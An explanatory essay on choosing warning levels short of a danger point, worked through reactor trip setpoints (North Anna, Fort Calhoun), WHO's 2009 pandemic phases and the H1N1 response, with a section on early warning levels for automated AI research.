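# Setting warning levels below the danger point: reactors, pandemics, volcanoes and automated AI research

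## What it means to warn before the danger point

People use early-warning levels to manage hazards that become hard or impossible to stop once they are fully under way. They choose a state well short of the catastrophe, watch for it, and respond when that state is reached, while a response can still work. Nuclear engineers do this with reactor power, the World Health Organization (WHO) with the spread of new influenza viruses, and volcanologists with unrest beneath a volcano. AI developers have recently begun to do it with the use of AI to build better AI.

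Reactors are the simplest case. Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor, shuts down automatically when measured power reaches 109 per cent of the normal maximum. Babcock & Wilcox plants shut down at 105.5 per cent, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text *Pressurized Water Reactor B&W Technology Crosstraining Course Manual* (2008). The fuel is still sound when the shutdown begins. In normal operation, the hottest stretch of fuel rod in an AP1000 produces 14.9 kilowatts per foot, and the limit for keeping the centre of the fuel from melting is about 50 per cent higher, at 22.5, according to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*.

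The reactor stops so early because stopping takes time. In the Babcock & Wilcox design, four separate channels of sensors monitor the core. When any two detect that a reading has passed its limit, the protection system cuts the electricity that holds up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core and halt the chain reaction. This shutdown, called a trip, takes a few seconds, and a power surge can keep growing until the rods are well into the core.

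The gap is also smaller than it looks. The 109 per cent refers to the whole reactor, while the 14.9 and 22.5 kilowatts per foot refer to its hottest spot, and a fault or an operator's mistake can raise the power unevenly. With the whole core at 118 per cent, the AP1000's designers allow for a hottest spot of up to 22.45 kilowatts per foot, just under the 22.5 limit. The nine points between 109 and 118 cover possible instrument errors.

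### The terms

The *danger point* is the state beyond which nobody can reliably prevent serious harm. It usually comes before the disaster. In the AP1000 reactor, it is the melting of the fuel. Melted fuel inside an intact reactor hurts no one, but it can destroy the metal cladding around it, which is one of the barriers that keep radioactive material in. The *warning level* is a state short of the danger point that calls for a stated response. In the AP1000, the level is 109 per cent power and the response is a shutdown. The *margin* is the distance between the warning level and the danger point, in whatever units the instruments use.

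A margin is useful because it gives people time to act. *Lead time* is the time the hazard takes to get from the warning level to the danger point. *Response time* is the time needed to detect the crossing, decide, act, and have the action take effect. If lead time does not exceed response time, the warning level is too high, however low it looks. For example, *Technical specifications*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires reactor operators to choose each automatic setting so that the protective action corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit.

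The same margin can give very different lead times. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons, which damps the reaction. If the boron slowly becomes more dilute, power rises gradually, and the Babcock & Wilcox plants rely on rising pressure to trip the reactor. If a control rod shoots out of the core, power jumps and pressure would respond too late, so the plants rely on measuring neutrons directly.

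The neutron count is a *leading indicator*, a measurement that changes before the danger grows, whereas a *lagging indicator* shows a change only after it has happened. The NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, which covers another plant with a 109 per cent trip, explains that neutrons are counted because some surges are too rapid for pressure and temperature measurements to detect. The neutrons multiply first, then the fuel heats up, and then the cooling water does. After the accident at Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox plants began to trip on an even earlier link in the chain of causes, the loss of the main supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. Previously they had tripped only when the pressure rose.

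Warnings fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is a warning after which the danger does not arrive, even if the warning was reasonable when given. A *late alarm* leaves too little time to respond, or never comes. Reactor designers try to avoid both, but they give priority to preventing late alarms. Under the NRC manual, no single failure may block a needed shutdown. A single failure also should not cause an unnecessary shutdown, but this aim gives way wherever the two conflict.

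False alarms are hard to count because a successful warning also ends with no disaster. After a reactor trip, engineers can usually work out from the instrument records how the power was changing and whether the fuel was in danger. It is much harder for a health ministry that closes schools and then sees no epidemic to tell whether the closures prevented one or the warning was a false alarm.

### Three systems

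The hazard at a nuclear reactor is a release of radioactive material from the core. Instruments monitor the reactor continuously and shut it down automatically at levels set to keep it from reaching its safety limits. Operators can also shut it down by hand if they judge that conditions are unsafe. If the reactor passes a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees.

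**Influenza pandemics.** The hazard is a new flu virus that spreads between people who have little immunity to it. National health authorities look for cases, and WHO assesses the global situation. WHO's pandemic guidance of April 2009 (WHO, 2009) used six global phases to help countries plan. Phases 1 to 3 corresponded to preparation, and phases 4 to 6 signalled a need to respond. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* has since presented four phases, which describe how a pandemic emerges and spreads but do not prescribe fixed national actions. Separately, the International Health Regulations set out the legal rights and obligations of 196 states on public health risks (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025).

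A volcanic eruption threatens people nearby and, through airborne ash, aircraft far away. In the United States, scientists at volcano observatories set alert levels under a US Geological Survey (USGS) system, using monitoring data and their knowledge of the hazard. The levels for people on the ground rise from Normal through Advisory and Watch to Warning, and a parallel colour code serves aviation. As the title of the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* suggests, the levels describe the state of the volcano, and civil authorities use them to decide what to do, including whether to move people.

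These systems differ most in how people know where the danger point is. Engineers calculate a reactor's limit. Experiments show that fresh uranium dioxide melts at 5,080°F (about 2,800°C). Engineers use models, checked against thermocouples inside test fuel, to estimate the temperature at the centre of each working pellet, which operators do not measure. The AP1000 reactor's designers limit this calculated temperature to 4,700°F. The melting point falls as the fuel is used, by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy that a tonne of uranium has produced. At the highest fuel use that the NRC has approved, it is roughly 4,720°F, just above the designers' limit.

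During an outbreak, people can count cases and see where the virus has spread, and WHO said in 2009 that it had based its revised pandemic phases on observable phenomena. But they cannot look up the number of cases at which containment becomes impossible. The spread of a virus also doesn't show how severe the pandemic will be. In later guidance, WHO accepts that nobody can predict severity beforehand and leaves each country to scale its response to what it finds.

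Scientists have to infer a volcano's state because they can't see the magma. In September 2015 the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory raised Mauna Loa from Normal to Advisory. For many months earthquakes had been more frequent than usual and the ground had been deforming, which its scientists took as signs that magma was collecting in shallow reservoirs. The observatory told residents in its Big Island Now column, *Assigning Volcano Alert Levels*, that an eruption was neither imminent nor certain. The Alaska Volcano Observatory lists volcanoes with too few instruments for that kind of judgement as Unassigned rather than Normal, because a lack of readings is not evidence that a volcano is calm.

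### Why automated AI research might need an early level

*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing some or all of the work of the people who build AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and choosing research ideas, designing experiments and writing their code, running them, and analysing the results. A researcher might ask a model for hypotheses and do the rest alone, or a company might hand the entire cycle to teams of AI systems. Companies are openly aiming for full automation. The paper reports that AI was already writing half of the new code at Google, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected an automated AI researcher by 2028.

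The concern about automated AI research is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, and the more capable systems that result find further improvements. Many copies can work in parallel, day and night, as long as there are chips to run them. Faster research would bring the benefits of AI sooner and could speed up defences against misuse. But it could also bring destructive capabilities sooner, including help with weapons of mass destruction, and these might arrive before the defences.

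Governments and other institutions might not speed up to match. Suppose a government needs two years to understand a new capability and pass a law on it. If the *pace of progress* (how fast AI capabilities improve relative to a baseline period) rose to 4×, the law would take effect after eight baseline years' worth of progress, and it might well address a technology no longer in use.

People's ability to respond may also weaken as AI research becomes more automated, whereas a reactor's control rods don't fall more slowly when the reactor is more powerful. Chan and colleagues point out that a company with automated researchers might employ fewer human ones, that those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and that they would have far more code and experiments to check. Automation could also help, since AI systems leave extensive logs and can review each other's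 work. People would want to find out whether this help keeps up with the extra checking while they still have staff who can tell.

Some people want a warning level well short of the full replacement of human researchers, because an alarm that sounds only at full replacement may come when lead time is shortest and the fewest people understand the work. Much of the evidence for full replacement also lags, since staff numbers and the division of spending between people and computers change after a company has reorganised its research. Chan and colleagues treat tests of what AI systems can do as leading indicators, because they show that automation is possible before anyone relies on it. But the tests are imperfect indicators, as a high score does not show how much faster a real laboratory works.

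A serious argument against warning early is that the loop may turn out to be weak, because experiments need computing power that software improvements cannot provide and new tools take time to fit into real work. An early level would then produce false alarms, and a heavy response to them would delay useful technology without any benefit. Chan and colleagues think that at least some speed-up is plausible, which still leaves a wide range of outcomes. That uncertainty seems a better argument for making the first response mild than for having no early level. More measurement and outside scrutiny would be a small burden if the loop is weak. If it is strong, waiting for proof would use up the time in which a response could work, and rapid progress could push governments into hasty or unenforceable restrictions. AI developers have already written levels of this general kind into their safety policies,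 and in 2026 Anthropic declared that one of its levels had been met.

### The order of the work

Anyone who sets such a level, for a reactor or for a research programme, has the same decisions to make, and they build on one another:

1. Find the danger point. For a reactor this is the melting of the fuel. For automated AI research nobody has calculated it, and people do not agree on what state they should be looking for.
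2. Choose what to measure. It should change early, and somebody has to be able to measure it reliably.
3. Decide how far below the danger point to warn. This depends on how fast the hazard can move and how long the response takes.
4. Weigh false alarms against late ones. A lower level produces more of the former and fewer of the latter, so the choice depends on what each would cost.
5. Attach an action to the level, and name who must take it.

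In practice, people work through this list more than once, because changing the action changes how early the warning must come. Dropping control rods takes seconds, for example, while passing a law takes years.

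## Reactors: working back from a known limit

Reactor engineers start from the damage they want to prevent and work backwards to an instrument reading. In the United States, the governing rule is *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.36. Technical specifications are binding limits on how a plant may run. They come from the plant's safety analysis, the owner's study of what could go wrong and how the plant would respond. If the analysts used a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, for example, the NRC imposes that figure as the limit and attaches it to the operating licence.

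### Layers of limits

The outermost layer is the *safety limit*. It bounds a quantity such as fuel temperature or coolant pressure to keep the barriers around the radioactive material intact. An operator who exceeds one must shut down, notify the NRC, find the cause, and wait for permission to restart. The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a template of standard technical specifications for Westinghouse plants, allows one hour to get back within the limit and reach hot standby, where the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot. If coolant pressure exceeds its limit when the reactor is already shut down, the operator has five minutes to bring it back down, because a cooler steel vessel is more brittle.

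The *limiting safety system settings* are readings inside the safety limits at which automatic devices must act. After a trip in which everything works, 10 CFR 50.36 does not require the owner to get NRC approval before restarting. If the protection system turns out not to work properly, this part of the rule requires the owner to take appropriate action, which may include shutting down, and to notify the NRC and record the cause.

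The innermost layer, the *limiting condition for operation*, is the lowest level of performance, mostly of equipment, that safe operation requires. Owners must set one for instruments that detect damage to the coolant system, for the starting conditions that accident analysts assume, for the equipment that would deal with an accident, and for anything else that experience or risk calculations show to be important. In a letter to reactor owners, the NRC said the main purpose is to keep every duplicate of the safety equipment working, so that the plant can tolerate the failure of one.

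A plant that falls short of one of these conditions must shut down or follow a remedy written in advance, usually with a deadline. Suppose one control rod is more than 12 steps out of line with its group. Under the Westinghouse template, the operators have an hour to confirm that they could still shut the reactor down with the required margin, or to start adding boron to restore that margin. They have two hours to cut power to 75 per cent and five days to confirm that the safety analysis still holds. If they miss a deadline, they must reach hot standby within six hours. When no written remedy fits the problem, they have one hour to begin shutting down, seven hours to reach hot standby and 37 hours to reach cold shutdown.

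These deadlines are much longer than the few seconds of a trip because a weakened defence does no harm until something else goes wrong, so the operators usually have time to repair it. But they have to know that it is weak, so the template treats a missed inspection almost as severely as a failed one. An owner who discovers that a required test is overdue gets at least 24 hours to carry it out. If the test is still not done by then, the equipment counts as not meeting its condition, even if it is in perfect order.

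The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses much the same structure, which it calls *operational limits and conditions*. These also go from safety limits to safety system settings to limits for normal operation, and they include required tests and actions.

The United States has added Part 53, newer licensing rules meant to suit reactors of any design. Its counterpart to the older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, keeps the limiting conditions for operation and the tests. It calls for limits on the amount of radioactive material that an accident could release, and for operating limits that protect whatever safety functions the design relies on, instead of mentioning safety limits or automatic settings by name. The section has no clause about permission to restart.

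This wording is easier to apply to a reactor with liquid fuel, where a limit on melting would make no sense. It also leaves more for the designer to argue and the regulator to check, because the rule no longer specifies which barrier the limits must protect.

### From damage to a setpoint

A reactor's fuel can be damaged by melting at the centre of a pellet or by losing cooling at the surface of the rod. Water cools a hot rod well even when it boils, because small bubbles form on the metal, break away and carry heat off. If the rod gives off too much heat for the water around it, the bubbles merge into a film of steam. Engineers call this change *departure from nucleate boiling*. Steam conducts heat poorly, so the cladding heats up sharply and may fail.

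Engineers measure the distance from this limit by dividing the heat flow at which a film of steam would form by the actual heat flow at the same spot. At a ratio of 1, the formula they have fitted to laboratory tests predicts that the film appears. The Westinghouse template gives 1.17 as a typical safety limit, which means that no spot may give off more than about 85 per cent of the predicted heat flow. The remaining 15 per cent allows for scatter in the tests, because the formula sometimes overestimates the heat flow at which the film forms.

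Operators cannot directly measure this ratio or the temperature at the centre of a pellet, so the protection system has to use things they can measure, such as neutrons, pressure and coolant temperature. A 1977 report in the NRC's files on Westinghouse reactors describes two trips, one to protect against the steam film and the other against melting. Both are based on how much the coolant warms up as it crosses the core, which is roughly proportional to the core's power.

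For each trip they rely on, analysts simulate the accidents it has to stop. They assume the trip acts at a particular reading, called the *analytical limit*, and check that the simulated reactor stays within its safety limits. The simulation has to allow for delay. In the Westinghouse template, the trip system's response time runs from when the measured quantity passes the setpoint until the coils that grip the control rods lose their voltage, after which the rods still have to fall. A slower system would need a lower analytical limit, because the power could rise further before the rods took effect.

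Engineers put the setpoint below the analytical limit by at least the instrument error they expect. An instrument that reads four points low shows 118 per cent when the true power is 122, so if the setpoint were at the analytical limit, the power could exceed that limit before the reading reached the setpoint.

They could simply add up every possible error, but independent errors rarely all push in the same direction at once. The usual method is to take the square root of the sum of the squares:

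total error = √(a² + b² + c² + …)

Independent errors are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 3 and 4 points give 5 points, not 7. The method fails if the errors are linked. A technician, for example, cannot set an instrument more accurately than the voltmeter used to check it. *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Reagan, Tuley and colleagues, 2000) therefore adds the voltmeter's error to the calibration error before squaring. If an error always pushes the same way, the paper adds it in full after taking the square root.

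The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) also accepts a convention, called 95/95, for estimating how large each error might be. The allowance for each random error must have a 95 per cent probability of covering it, and engineers must have enough data to be 95 per cent confident of that. If they have too little data, they must use a cautious upper bound and document their reasons. The convention comes from the 2018 edition of standard 67.04.01, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) reaffirmed in 2025. Earlier editions explained how to combine the errors but not how cautious to be about each one.

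The allowance for drift, the slow change in an instrument between calibrations, can depend heavily on whether successive changes are assumed to be independent. The NRC guide gives the example of a sensor whose maker allows for 0.25 per cent drift in six months, used in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. If the sensor keeps drifting in the same direction, the allowance should be four times as large, or 1 per cent. If each six-month change is independent of the last, the square-root method gives 0.5 per cent. Regulators and industry have argued over which to use. The obvious way to settle it for a given instrument is to check its past calibration records.

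### The high-power trip at North Anna

The power company Dominion published the full calculation for its North Anna plant in Virginia, which has Westinghouse reactors. The analytical limit for the high-power trip is 118 per cent of rated power. Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) lists the errors as percentages of the instrument's range, which runs to 120 per cent power. Converted to points of rated power, they are:

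| Source of error | Size in points |
|---|---|
| Effects outside the instruments (three separate errors) | 5.0, 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Calibration of one electronic module, plus its test equipment | 1.0 + 1.13 |
| Calibration of another module, plus its test equipment | 0.12 + 0.13 |
| Drift of the electronics | 1.2 |
| Temperature around the electronics | 0.6 |

Adding the linked pairs of errors first, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares, gives a total of about 6.3 points. The highest acceptable setpoint is therefore 118 minus 6.3, or 111.7 per cent. If Dominion had just added all the errors together, the total would have been 13.2 points and the reactor would have had to trip at 104.8 per cent, less than three points above the 102 per cent that normal operation can reach.

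Most of the 6.3 points comes from the five-point error in the relation between the reactor and what the detectors pick up. Even perfect electronics, perfectly calibrated, would reduce the total by only about half a point. An owner who wants a smaller margin should therefore work on the five-point error first.

Dominion in fact sets the trip at 109 per cent. The whole staircase looks like this:

| Level | Per cent of rated power |
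|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 118 |
| Highest acceptable setpoint | 111.7 |
| Allowable value in use | 110 |
| Setpoint in use | 109 |
| Top of normal operation | 102 |
| Full power | 100 |

Of the nine points between the setpoint and the analytical limit, 6.3 cover known errors and 2.7 are spare. The *WOG STS* of 2004, an earlier edition of the standard specifications, calls a setpoint with extra margin *nominal* and one without it *limiting*. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single channel would be off by at least 6.3 points in the dangerous direction about once in 40 times, but by at least nine points only about once in 400.

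The *allowable value* is for testing. Technicians periodically feed an artificial signal into a channel to see where it trips. It will rarely trip at exactly 109 per cent, but if it trips above 110, they must treat the channel as out of order.

Dominion could have justified an allowable value of up to 112.1, which leaves 5.9 points below 118 for errors the test cannot reveal. The test checks the electronics but misses errors elsewhere, such as those in the relation between neutrons and power. In 2003 the NRC's staff objected that some plants calculated their allowable values by a method that could use up this margin. In the worst case, a channel could pass its test and still trip too late in an accident.

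Since then the NRC has moved away from using the allowable value to test whether a channel works. Its 2021 guide instead uses a band on both sides of the last setting. A channel that has drifted down to 105 per cent would trip early, which is safe, but it is not behaving as the engineers assumed, so technicians must evaluate it before returning it to service.

Other plants use similar figures. Reagan and colleagues give the same analytical limit of 118 per cent and setpoint of 109 for Beaver Valley 2 in Pennsylvania, with an allowable value of 109.5. But the industry took a long time to do these calculations consistently. Dominion's Surry plant dates from before the standard specifications of the 1970s, and its original settings left no allowance for errors found in testing. When the company checked them by modern methods, it found many unacceptable, even though the danger point had been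 known for decades. It revised 16 trip settings and 11 settings for other safety systems, and the NRC approved the changes in 2008.

A setpoint also has to be far enough above normal operation, and some quantities leave much more room for this than power does. At Dominion's Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, the water level in the steam generators normally stays below 49 per cent of the measured range, and the analytical limit is 100 per cent. After allowing for errors, the company could have set the trip at 92 per cent. It kept the existing setting of 66.5 per cent, which is more than 25 points lower but still well above normal levels. Reactor power leaves less room because owners want to run at 100 per cent all the time, so the setpoint has to fit between that level and the analytical limit.

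A fixed level of 109 per cent would also give little protection during start-up, when a jump from 10 per cent power to 60 would be a serious fault but would not reach it. North Anna has a second trip at 25 per cent for this stage. The Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska used a variable setpoint that could be no more than 10 points above the current power. It fell automatically with power, but an operator had to raise it by hand as power rose, so the reactor could not climb far without a person's agreement at each step.

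### Voting, and faults that channels share

Even a well-chosen setpoint is useless if the channel that watches it breaks, so plants have several channels and trip when enough of them agree. Suppose that each channel has a 0.01 chance of tripping falsely and a 0.01 chance of failing to trip when it should, and that the channels fail independently. The chances for the whole system depend on how many channels there are and how many have to agree:

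| Arrangement | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Both of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Any two of four | 0.0006 | 0.000004 |

With two channels, the designer can only reduce false trips by accepting more missed trips, or vice versa. With four channels and a rule that any two can trip the reactor, both mistakes become rarer. A false trip requires at least two channels to be wrong together. There are six possible pairs, so the chance is about 6 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0006. A missed trip requires at least three channels to fail. There are four possible sets of three, so the chance is about 4 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000004. Missed trips are about 150 times rarer than false ones, which fits the priority that reactor designers give to preventing late alarms.

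The fourth channel also makes maintenance safer. If technicians take one channel out of service and the other three vote two out of three, the chance of a missed trip rises to 0.0003, about 75 times higher than before. Technicians can instead leave the disconnected channel in its tripped state, so that any one of the other three can stop the reactor. The chance of a missed trip then falls below its usual level, to one in a million, but the chance of a false trip rises to 0.03. Either way, the plant loses some of its protection, so the specifications limit running with a channel missing.

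All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. If one fault in ten affects all four channels at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*, the chance of a missed trip is at least a tenth of 0.01, or 0.001. That is 250 times the chance in the table and only ten times lower than for a single channel. Adding a fifth or sixth channel of the same kind would make almost no difference, because the shared fault would disable those too.

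All four channels can share a fault if they contain the same defective part or if a technician makes the same mistake on each. According to Reagan and colleagues, technicians at Beaver Valley usually calibrated an instrument with the same test equipment they used to check it for drift. A faulty voltmeter could therefore cause errors in all four channels that later checks would miss.

The main defence is to use different kinds of equipment for the same job. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a French-designed reactor for the American market in which the trip signal goes to two types of switch, breakers and contactors. Either type can cut the power that holds up the control rods. A defect in one type would leave the other working, though both would still depend on getting the signal.

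Different kinds of measurement can help in the same way, but they can also cause new false trips. At Fort Calhoun, each channel estimated the reactor's power from both neutrons and coolant temperature, with temperature as a backup in case the neutron signal failed. But the temperature varied across the outlet pipe, because hotter water from the middle of the core tended to leave along the top and cooler water from the edges along the bottom. When this pattern shifted, two of the four channels showed a rise in power that had not happened.

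False readings in two channels are enough to trip the reactor. Omaha Public Power District's *Fort Calhoun Station Unit No. 1 License Amendment Request* (2002) reports that the plant's owner first saw this effect in 1989 and then six times between June 2001 and February 2002. A single change in the flow of water produced both false readings, which would rarely have coincided if the channels had been independent.

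### The price of the margin

To reduce false trips, the owner asked the NRC to raise the setpoint from 107 to 109 per cent. A false trip interrupts electricity generation and needlessly puts the safety equipment through a sudden shutdown. The owner proposed to keep the analytical limit at 112 per cent, where it had been since the plant opened in 1973, so the change would reduce the margin between the setpoint and the limit from five percentage points to three.

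Fort Calhoun's engineers originally allowed 5.5 points for errors, which gave a setpoint of 106.5. Later calculations put the error at 2.32 points. With the setpoint at 107, this left 2.68 points, which the engineers kept as a general allowance for the gap between measured and actual power during rapid changes. By 2002, new computer models could calculate that gap separately for each accident. The owner argued that it no longer needed most of the general allowance and could use two points of it to avoid false trips, leaving 0.68.

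The owner told the NRC that this was not a significant reduction in safety, because the simulated accidents still ended within their limits. That argument is fair if the models are accurate. But a general allowance, unlike a model, also covers errors that nobody has thought of. The shifting water was itself a surprise when it first appeared, 16 years after the plant opened.

False and unnecessary trips have become much less common across the industry. In the early 1980s a typical US reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year, and since the 2000s the average has been below one. Higher setpoints probably explain little of this. Fort Calhoun's rose by only half a point in its first 29 years, too little to prevent many trips. More reliable equipment and fewer maintenance mistakes are likelier causes. Both remove faults that trigger false alarms, so the warning level can stay where it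 is.

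## Pandemics: choosing what the levels measure

A flu pandemic has no single quantity that planners can watch, as reactor operators watch power. Planners could track how easily the virus passes between people, how many countries it has reached, how many patients die, or how full the hospitals are. These measures do not rise together, and some become known months after others. WHO has changed which measures its levels use several times since 1999. The version it published in April 2009 relied on geographic spread, and WHO had to apply it to a new virus within days.

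### The phases of 1999, 2005 and 2009

WHO published its first global plan for a flu pandemic two years after the bird flu virus H5N1 infected people in Hong Kong. H5N1 kills about 60 per cent of the people confirmed to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Fear of that virus shaped the next decade of planning, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), a report by a committee of outside experts chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg.

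The 1999 plan put the warning stages inside a "phase 0", which ran from the first report of a new virus in a person to confirmed spread between people. Phase 1 was the start of the pandemic, and declaring it originally depended on severity as well as spread. WHO would declare it when the virus had caused several outbreaks in one country, had spread to other countries, and seemed likely to cause serious illness and death in at least part of the population.

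In 2005 WHO moved to six phases and stopped using severity to define them. The middle phases used the size of an outbreak to judge how well the virus had adapted to people. For example, a cluster of fewer than 25 cases lasting less than two weeks would be phase 4, and one of 25 to 50 cases lasting two to four weeks would be phase 5. This was hard to apply, because a small cluster could mean that the virus was poorly adapted or that the health service had missed other cases.

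By May 2007 nearly every WHO member had a national plan based on the 2005 guidance. The 2009 revision therefore kept six phases but tied them more closely to things people could observe. Phases 1 to 3 covered flu viruses in animals and occasional human infections. The upper three were:

| Phase | Criterion | Chance of a pandemic | Action in affected countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Verified human-to-human transmission of an animal flu virus, or a human-animal mixture, that can sustain community-level outbreaks | Medium to high | Rapid containment |
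| 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks of the same virus in at least two countries of one WHO region | High to certain | Pandemic response |
| 6 | As phase 5, plus sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one other country in another WHO region | Pandemic in progress | Pandemic response |

None of these criteria concerns how ill people become. Phases 5 and 6 differ only in where the outbreaks are, and WHO's regions are an uneven measure of spread. Sustained outbreaks in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan would have met the test for phase 6 because Pakistan is in a different region from the other two, while outbreaks in every country of Europe would have stayed at phase 5 because Europe is a single region.

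Phase 4 was roughly the only stage at which WHO hoped to stop a new virus at its source. If the danger point is when containment becomes impossible, phases 5 and 6 come after it, so they are lagging indicators for the world as a whole. They were still warnings for countries the virus had not yet reached, and the plan called for those countries to get ready.

### Why WHO left severity out

A few laboratory results can show that a virus has reached a new country. To know how deadly it is, doctors need to count both deaths and infections, and the early counts mislead. The virus can look milder than it is because people may die weeks after they fall ill, or deadlier because mild cases often go uncounted.

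The 2009 virus, a new strain of H1N1 flu that came from pigs, shows how large the error can be. On 24 April 2009 Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. Dividing deaths by cases gives a death rate of about 6 per cent, at least twice the rate estimated for the pandemic of 1918, which killed 20 to 50 million people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated that the virus caused about 61 million cases and 12,500 deaths in the United States in its first year. That is a death rate of 0.02 per cent, almost 300 times lower than the early figure from Mexico.

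In 2007 the CDC had introduced a severity index with five categories, based on the share of patients who die. The early Mexican figures would have put the new virus in category 5, the worst, and the final American figures in category 1.

Better data did not settle the matter quickly. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, many of them young, and 41 per cent of those 58 died. In August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of deaths.

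Vaccine makers could not wait until it was clear how severe the 2009 pandemic would be. They first need a strain that suits production, which they then grow, usually in chicken eggs. WHO defined the strain by late May, but the virus grew poorly in eggs, and the first vaccine became available about five months later. In the United States, the autumn wave peaked in late October. WHO's review committee concluded that severity was still very uncertain well after countries would have needed to place vaccine orders.

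This is a good argument for ordering vaccine on evidence of spread alone, but a weaker one for basing every other decision on spread. A government can close schools within days, so it can wait for better figures on severity first, but a single scale gives the same signal for closing schools as for ordering vaccine.

### April to June 2009

Mexico's first cases, in February and early March, looked like the end of the normal flu season. By 6 April an outbreak in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people, had reached 444 cases. On 12 April Mexico told WHO's regional office that the event might be an international emergency. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the virus from Mexican patients was genetically identical to the one from two children in southern California, who had both recovered.

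WHO convened an Emergency Committee of outside experts on 25 April. On its advice, Director-General Margaret Chan declared a *public health emergency of international concern*, the first under the International Health Regulations. The committee wanted more information before it changed the pandemic phase, which stayed at 3.

Two days later laboratories had also confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, and WHO moved to phase 4. The main action planned for that phase was to contain the virus at its source with quarantine and antiviral drugs. Modellers had estimated that health workers would have three weeks at most to do this. The La Gloria outbreak had passed 400 cases exactly three weeks before the move to phase 4, and the committee advised at its meeting on the move that containment was no longer possible. Phase 4 came too late to start the action it was designed for. WHO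 had accepted a donation of three million courses of the antiviral drug oseltamivir for containment, but it instead sent three million courses to Mexico and 71 low-income countries to treat patients.

On 29 April, with 148 confirmed cases in nine countries, WHO declared phase 5, its second increase in two days. The phase then stayed the same for 43 days while confirmed cases grew about 180-fold, to 26,563 in 73 countries on 9 June. Some of that growth came from more testing, but the scale counted regions, so even a real increase in cases within a region already counted could not raise the phase.

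On 11 May WHO reported that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people. At the World Health Assembly that month, Britain, Japan and other countries asked WHO to consider severity before it moved to phase 6. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge of the response, told reporters on 9 June that phase 6 would mean wider spread, not worse illness. He acknowledged that people would expect a higher number to mean more concern.

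WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, when the Emergency Committee unanimously agreed that the virus had become established in a second region. Chan called the pandemic moderate in the same announcement.

The declaration of phase 6 also activated contracts that some governments had signed with vaccine makers in advance. Britain, for example, had reserved enough vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter to give everyone in the country two doses. Such contracts secure a place in the queue when vaccine is scarce, and phase 6 suited them as a trigger because it was public and neither side controlled it. But the buyers had planned for a severe pandemic, and phase 6 did not depend on severity.

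At first there was too little vaccine. By the time supplies had grown, tests had shown that one dose was enough for most people, and in some countries the public had lost interest. In January 2010, France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered. WHO eventually distributed 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but many populations had little or no access to vaccine during the pandemic.

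### The dispute over phase 6

A WHO web document had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In 2009 WHO changed some of its online documents to match its pandemic phase criteria, without notice or explanation. Critics concluded that WHO had made its definition easier to meet so that it could declare a pandemic.

Peter Doshi, an American researcher, disagreed with both the critics and WHO's defenders in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, which WHO's own journal published in 2011. He argued that WHO could not have changed its definition because it had never formally adopted one. It had criteria for phases and, separately, various descriptions of what a pandemic would be like. He thought the lack of a definition revealed an assumption that a new virus that spread worldwide would also be catastrophic.

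The dates are also evidence against the charge that WHO rewrote the criteria for H1N1. WHO had dropped severity in 2005, and work on the 2009 revision began in November 2007. But Doshi's criticism still holds. Planners preparing for a disease as deadly as H5N1 had built a scale to measure spread, and they had no agreed response to a mild virus that spread widely.

Other critics suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had taken money from companies that made them. WHO had not published these interests. That month the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, acting on a report by the British politician Paul Flynn, criticised WHO and national governments for waste, unjustified alarm and a lack of transparency.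 WHO was still keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret. When it published them in August 2010, it also disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO had not considered any of these serious enough to exclude anyone.

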